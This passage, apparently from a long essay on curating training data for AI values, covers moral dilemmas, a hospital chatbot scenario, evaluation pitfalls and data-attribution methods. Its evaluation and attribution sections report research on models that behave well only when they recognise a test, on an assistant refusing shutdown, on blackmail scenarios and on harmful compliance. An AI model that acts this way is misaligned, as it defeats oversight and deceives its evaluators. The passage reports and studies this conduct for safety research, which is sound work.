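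Stenseke warns of disciplinary capture, in which one field imposes its standards on a joint project. Engineers may reduce a moral problem to whatever a program can count, as GenEth does to some extent with its scores. He cites a survey in which 28 of 50 systems used ethics based on duties, consequences or both. Duties translate easily into "if X, do Y" rules, and consequences into rewards. Philosophers can cause the opposite problem by insisting on concepts that nobody can program, or by ruling out moral machines because machines lack some human quality.

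He suggests that philosophers work out what a machine ought to do while engineers work out what it can do, with each group revising its answer in light of the other's. Before they start, they should compare their views on ten topics, including autonomy, rationality, what makes an action good and why the machine is worth building. The advice is sensible, but the paper does not test it on a real project. The paper also leaves out the people who will use the machine, who may disagree with both professions about why it is worth building.

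### Dilemmas without a right answer

A team can include all the right people and still write unsuitable scenarios. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that researchers misuse trolley problems when they treat a machine's answers as proof that it makes ethical decisions. Philosophers designed these problems to expose conflicts between theories and intuitions. Most people would divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a footbridge to save the same five. Both choices trade one life for five, so comparing them can help to show what else people care about, but neither case comes with a correct answer for scoring a machine.

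LaCroix and Luccioni developed the argument in 2025, using the Moral Machine, an online game that asks people whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. A car that matched the responses would agree with the average player. Calling the car ethical would assume that there are objective moral facts and that the players' answers capture them. Philosophers dispute the first assumption, and nothing in the game supports the second. They also argue that no fixed test can cover every rare situation in which a machine might do harm. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that a benchmark for ethics is impossible and that developers should talk about values instead, because doing so makes them say whose values they mean.

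Developers can accept most of this and still use tests. A hospital can check whether its chatbot lies to patients without deciding whether moral facts exist, as long as it says who set the standard. Rare situations also limit what tests of car brakes can show, but engineers still run them. The argument is strongest against tests that force a choice between two bad options and mark one as correct.

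Such dilemmas are also risky in a training set. A single label on a real dilemma teaches a model that the question is settled, and the two-option format leaves out asking for help or finding a third course. Curators could instead use pairs of dilemmas early on to learn which details change people's judgments, then write training scenarios that vary those details. LaCroix himself accepts that dilemmas have some proper uses in machine ethics.

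### Experts or the public

The main argument for experts is that they know things other people don't. Someone without medical training may not realise that a worrying scan is not yet a diagnosis. A few experts can also work through a case in more detail than a thousand voters. But ethicists agree less than Anderson and Anderson's plan requires. Stenseke cites a survey which concluded that philosophers have no consensus on most major philosophical questions. Ethicists may still agree on many cases, but someone has to select them, and that choice can decide the verdict.

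One argument for involving the public is fairness. Huang and colleagues follow Gabriel, who wrote that the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory. People who disagree with the outcome may accept it if they had an equal say. People harmed by a system are also well placed to recognise the harm, as in STELA. But the public can share a prejudice, as Talat and colleagues pointed out about Delphi's annotators, and most voters will never have faced the situation they are voting on.

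Organisers also keep a good deal of power when they involve the public. In Collective Constitutional AI, they chose the example statements, removed unsuitable ones and set the cut-off. OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which changes to adopt. It acknowledges that a process with many automated steps may not seem legitimate enough, because the steps are hard to interpret.

The only direct evidence comes from the two models that Huang and colleagues trained. Using the public's principles did not make the model less capable and may have made it less biased, so fear of worse performance is a weak reason to leave the public out. No similar experiment has compared scenarios written by ethicists with scenarios written by patients or voters. Until one does, it seems reasonable to let experts decide questions of fact and let affected people say which outcomes would hurt them. Neither group has a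 special claim to settle the trade-offs between those outcomes, so an accountable institution should do that and publish its reasons.

### A worked example: hiding a diagnosis

Suppose a hospital wants to train a chatbot that can read medical records and answer patients' messages. A scan suggests that a 74-year-old man has pancreatic cancer. His daughter writes that he would lose hope if he knew, and asks the chatbot to tell him he has an ulcer. That evening, he asks the chatbot what the scan found.

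The table shows what each member of a design team might add. These contributions are invented, and a real team would have to ask.

| Contributor | What they point out | New version of the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | The scan needs a biopsy to confirm it, and his doctor has not spoken to him yet. | The biopsy confirms cancer, and he must choose a treatment tomorrow. |
| Lawyer | The daughter may have no right to see his results. The rules depend on the country, his consent and whether he can make his own decisions. | He has signed a form that lets her receive his results. |
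| Ethicist | Saying "ulcer" is a lie, while leaving the news to his doctor is not. | He has told the hospital that he does not want to know. |
| Patients from a culture where the patient usually hears first | They would feel betrayed if a relative knew before them, and would want time to put their affairs in order. | He asks whether his daughter already knows. |
| Patients from a culture where the family often hears first | Reading such news alone at night, from a machine, would be cruel. | He asks the assistant to discuss his illness only with his daughter. |

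An engineer also needs to say what the assistant can do. If the assistant cannot see consent forms, a scenario that depends on one will teach it to guess.

The team could probably agree on several answers. In the original case, the assistant should not say "ulcer" or announce a cancer that nobody has confirmed. It could tell the patient that his doctor needs to explain the results, offer to arrange a call and ask whether he wants someone with him. It should tell the daughter that it will not lie to him, but it should not confirm results she has no right to see. If he must choose a treatment tomorrow, it should alert his doctor at once that he doesn't know the diagnosis. If he has asked not to know, it should respect that, but check again if he starts asking questions.

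They may not agree on whether the assistant should mention the results before he asks. The curator can keep both answers, record who gave each one, and let the hospital choose. She should also recruit several patients from each culture, and make sure the training data doesn't teach the assistant to guess a patient's wishes from his surname.

A language model could then combine these details into a few hundred conversations, with loving daughters in some and greedy ones in others. The team could read a sample. The patients might also suggest that the assistant ask the man when he first arrives, before any scan, how much he wants to know and whom else the hospital should tell. No version of the evening conversation includes this step.

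## Checking what a training set has taught

Suppose the hospital trains its chatbot on those conversations, tests it on 100 more written by the same language model, and finds no lies. The chatbot may have learned not to deceive patients, or it may have learned just to mention the doctor when a daughter writes in about a scan. Either rule would give a perfect score on this test. To tell them apart, the hospital would need a different kind of case, such as a nurse asking the chatbot to tell a patient that the hospital's delay was his own fault.

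A high score on a test that resembles the training data is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general. Training on near-copies of Anthropic's blackmail tests improved the model's scores on those tests more than it improved its general conduct, and the effects in OpenAI's experiment weakened as the tests became less similar to the training documents.

A test can also miss failures that occur in real use. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) examined the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute for AI. After preference training, the model still refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, but it complied about 7% of the time when the request came with a harmless formatting instruction. Users often add such instructions, but standard safety tests usually leave them out.

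### Reciting a principle and acting on it

A model can also state its principles correctly and still break them. After Baines and colleagues changed 2% of the fine-tuning examples, their model recalled its charter as well as before but mostly chose the cheapest crew. Kutasov and colleagues looked for a similar gap between recall and conduct in models trained on documents about Claude's constitution. They trained experimental models on different mixtures and amounts of these documents, then on a small, general set of conversations. They tested each model's factual recall of the constitution, its answers to open-ended questions about values, and its conduct in the blackmail scenario.

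Models that recalled more of the constitution also did better on the open-ended questions and the blackmail test. The researchers conclude that the models had "somewhat" internalised the content and were not simply reciting it. That seems fair, but the correlation doesn't show that knowing the constitution caused the better conduct. The amount of training text also varied between the models, and more text could have improved recall and conduct separately. Reinforcement learning improved factual recall without improving the open-ended answers, and the researchers do not know why.

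Tests of factual recall can also exaggerate the difference between two training sets. Documents taught the constitution much better than chats did when measured by factual recall, but only slightly better when measured by open-ended questions.

The gap between a model's answers about what Claude believes and its answers about what "you" believe is further evidence that the model has not fully adopted the norms it was taught. The gap remained even when the fine-tuning conversations included good answers in line with the constitution. A student can similarly explain what Kant thought about lying without agreeing with him. The hospital could ask its chatbot what a good assistant should tell the patient, ask what the chatbot itself would tell him, and then send it the patient's actual message. The reply to the actual message matters most, because an answer about what the chatbot would do is still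 only a description.

### When a model recognises a test

Some models may behave well in tests because they can tell they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it thinks are real and in none of those it thinks are tests. If it never recognises a test, its measured rate of misconduct is 20%. If further training teaches it to recognise three tests in four, the measured rate falls to 5%, although its conduct in real use has not changed.

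OpenAI's researchers say of their own experiment that training on documents about AI safety may have this effect, and that it could also make a model harder to monitor. They measured neither effect, so nobody knows how much of the improvement from such documents comes from recognition.

The pretraining data of the models that Kutasov and colleagues tested did not describe the blackmail scenario, but the models might still have recognized that it looked staged. It is not very realistic for an e-mail account to reveal an engineer's affair and the model's impending replacement on the same afternoon.

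Tests based on real use are harder for a model to recognise as tests. To test for deception, OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model write a new last turn. Another model then checks the new model's reasoning for signs of deception. The e-mail firm could test its model on old threads in the same way, although these contain only situations that have already come up.

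### Tracing conduct back to examples

When a test does reveal bad conduct, a curator will want to know which examples taught it. She could remove some, train again and compare, but nobody can retrain a large model once for every document. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining. They take a trained model, a behaviour and a set of training examples, and give each example z a score:

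influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

φ measures the behaviour, such as the log probability the e-mail model assigns to an interruption, and ∇φ is the direction of parameter change that would raise it fastest. L(z) is the model's penalty on the example z, and training on z moves the parameters in the direction −∇L(z), which lowers that penalty. The matrix H describes how sharply the total penalty curves in each direction, and its inverse allows larger movements in flatter directions. A positive score means that giving z more weight in training would make the interruption more likely.

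Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made this calculation practical for models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million in earlier work. In one case, they looked for the pretraining text that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the top passage was science fiction in which a ship's computer named Hal is sorry that the crew must leave.

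This fits the idea that models learn from fiction how AI characters behave. But the next passage was about a man close to death in a desert, so the model may have drawn on stories about survival in general.

The method has serious limits. It estimates the effect of small changes near the finished model, so it can miss larger reorganisations during training. Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the pretraining text, and they left out fine-tuning data even though the assistant in their example had been fine-tuned. They also found that influence was spread over many passages, so a curator who uses the method on pretraining data is unlikely to find just a few bad documents to delete.

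Scores based on a single conversation also tend to favour examples that share its wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replaced the conversation with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept, like the toxicity direction described earlier. They tested this on four fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were bad, including insecure code and bad medical advice. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones, trained again and had a language model score the retrained model for "evil". Ranking by concept worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

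A model trained on only the worst 10% to 20% of the examples could be more "evil" than one trained on the whole mixture. In small fine-tuning sets, then, a few examples can cause much of the harmful behavior.

Xiao and Aranguri traced the fault in OLMo 2 with a method that needed less computation. For each of 378,341 preference pairs, they subtracted the model's internal activity on the rejected answer from its activity on the preferred one. They compared the model's answers from before and after preference training in the same way, then looked for pairs whose difference pointed in the same direction as the difference between those answers. This led them to mislabelled pairs, in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

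They then repeated the preference training with 30,000 of the pairs removed or their labels swapped. Harmful answers fell by 63% when they removed the pairs and by 78% when they swapped the labels. Retraining makes this much better evidence than a ranking alone. They estimate that ranking the whole dataset costs about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for having a language model judge every pair. But they retrained for only one fault, and few other developers release the data and intermediate models that this check requires.

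### Screening examples before training

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, can flag risky examples before anyone trains on them. The curator starts with a description of a trait, such as flattery. A language model produces answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite. The persona vector, v, is the difference between the average internal activity on the two sets. The score for a training example is then

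v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where x is the request, y is the answer in the training data, y′ is the answer the model would give already, and a is the model's internal activity on each.

Suppose a very flattering training answer measures 3.0 along the flattery direction and the model's own answer measures 2.8. The score is the difference, 0.2. A milder training answer that measures 1.5, where the model's own measures 0.1, scores 1.4. The second example would probably teach the model more flattery, but someone reading the data could easily pass over it because it looks less objectionable.

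Kowal and colleagues tested this score independently. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions and 57 for a version of the score that doesn't use the model's own answers. Both versions worked well when the bad examples were similar to the behavior being tested. They were much less reliable when the bad examples were mistakes in school mathematics, which can also make a model misbehave, and the faster version sometimes missed the harmful examples entirely.

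The faster version did best on a real dataset of conversations written by people. A model trained on only the safest 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on everything, and its "evil" score was 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for the other model. Both scores are low, so this mainly shows that screening doesn't have to make a model less capable.

*DataShield* (2026) scores ordinary instruction data in a similar way, using a direction for compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples made it much easier to get harmful answers from two models, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones preserved their safety. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) planted traits in post-training data and found that filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits. Curators also have to identify a trait before they can screen for it, and nobody at the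 firm had noticed that seniors were interrupting juniors.

### Predicting what else will change

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict which faults a dataset would cause in a model trained on it. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 faults, including sycophancy and deception. They then measured how often a forecaster ranked a case where the fault appeared above one where it did not. Guessing would score 50%. The best of the leading language models scored 65% when asked directly. The team's own system scored 80% by combining a language model's reading of the data with how common each fault is and how the target model behaved before fine-tuning.

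The team also used these forecasts to remove risky conversations from a popular training set. This often reduced misconduct on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. The forecaster was trained on multiple-choice results, so its filter may have the same problem it was meant to detect.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues studied how training a model on one value changes its other values. A hospital that trains its chatbot to be compassionate, for instance, would want to know whether the chatbot becomes less honest. The researchers took 66 values from Claude's constitution and trained separate copies of four models, each on one value. They then tested each copy in scenarios where two values conflict.

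If a model favours honesty in 60% of its conflicts with other values before training on compassion and 80% afterwards, training has closed half the gap to 100%, and the score is 0.5. If the rate falls from 60% to 30%, it has halved, and the score is −0.5. The scores form a table of 49 trained values by 66 tested ones, which the researchers then tried to predict without using the trained copies.

The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one value affected tests of the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. Comparing the models' internal activity on examples of each value raised the correlation to 0.45. Neither measure could predict the effects perfectly, because compassion is exactly as similar to honesty as honesty is to compassion, while training may carry over more strongly in one direction. The researchers put the highest possible correlation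 for any such symmetric measure at 0.89.

A correlation of 0.45 is useful for deciding which side effects to test first, but too low to replace the tests. Liu and colleagues also applied the measure to sets of values. They trained a model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted replies that went against those values into its conversations. Models returned to their values more reliably when the values in their set had more similar internal representations, with a correlation of 0.43. The similarity of the written descriptions did not significantly predict this. Principles that seem to fit together on paper can therefore still be hard for a model to maintain when a conversation goes against them.

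### Which stage sets the expressed values

These checks take time, so it helps to know which data matters most. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed, and treated the average on a topic as the model's value.

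Fine-tuning changed these values quickly. A Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an early ChatGPT model, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, it became 15 points more likely to answer supportively. Each shift matched the most common stance in the training data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Both datasets are normally used to teach models to follow instructions rather than to shape their opinions.

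The researchers say preference training on two popular datasets then had minimal effect. That slightly understates it, since support on climate change rose by 20 points with one training method and 27 with another, but most of the fine-tuned values survived. The researchers attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets, which usually differ in style or length and rarely in the position they take.

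To test this, they made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. A common method that trains directly on pairs now raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, it moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. A method with a strong penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, like the one with β described earlier, had almost no effect.

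A curator with limited time should therefore begin with the fine-tuning conversations, including those that nobody chose for their values. Preference training can change a norm only if the answers in each pair differ on it. If both answers interrupt the junior but one is more polite, raters can teach the model only politeness. The curator should also look for pairs that differ by mistake, like the mislabelled ones in OLMo 2.

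Bhatia and colleagues did not examine pretraining or midtraining, so their study does not show that fine-tuning matters more than either. They also measured the opinions models gave in short answers, which may not match how the models act.

### A procedure for a curator

Suppose the firm has cleaned up its archive and wants to know whether its e-mail model still uses rank to determine who answers. The curator could test this as follows.

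1. Test the model on something unlike the training data. She could ask it to plan the speaking order for a meeting, or to summarise a call in which a junior had the right figure and a senior did not. Some cases should come from real work, and some should have nothing wrong with them.

2. Train a second model without the suspect threads. She should replace them with neutral ones, so that both training sets are the same size, and keep everything else the same. A third model, trained after deleting the same number of random threads, would show how much any deletion matters. Chen and colleagues got mixed results when they compared their filter with random deletion. The test also has to be large enough. With 200 cases per model, a fall in interruptions from 20% to 15% is well within chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points. With 2,000 cases it is about 1.2. Training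 runs vary by chance too, so she should repeat them if the firm can afford it.

3. Have people with different viewpoints grade the answers. Juniors, seniors and clients should each grade the same sample without seeing which model wrote it, and she should report their scores separately before averaging anything. If a language model grades the rest, she should check its grades against each group's. Agreement with the seniors alone would only show that it shares their view.

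4. Repeat the test after every later round of training, including rounds that have nothing to do with manners. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to watch for changes in between, by measuring seven traits, such as honesty and sycophancy, in the model's internal activity at each saved version. A sudden shift is a reason to run the full test early. If the interruptions return, she can start her search with the data added since the last version that passed.
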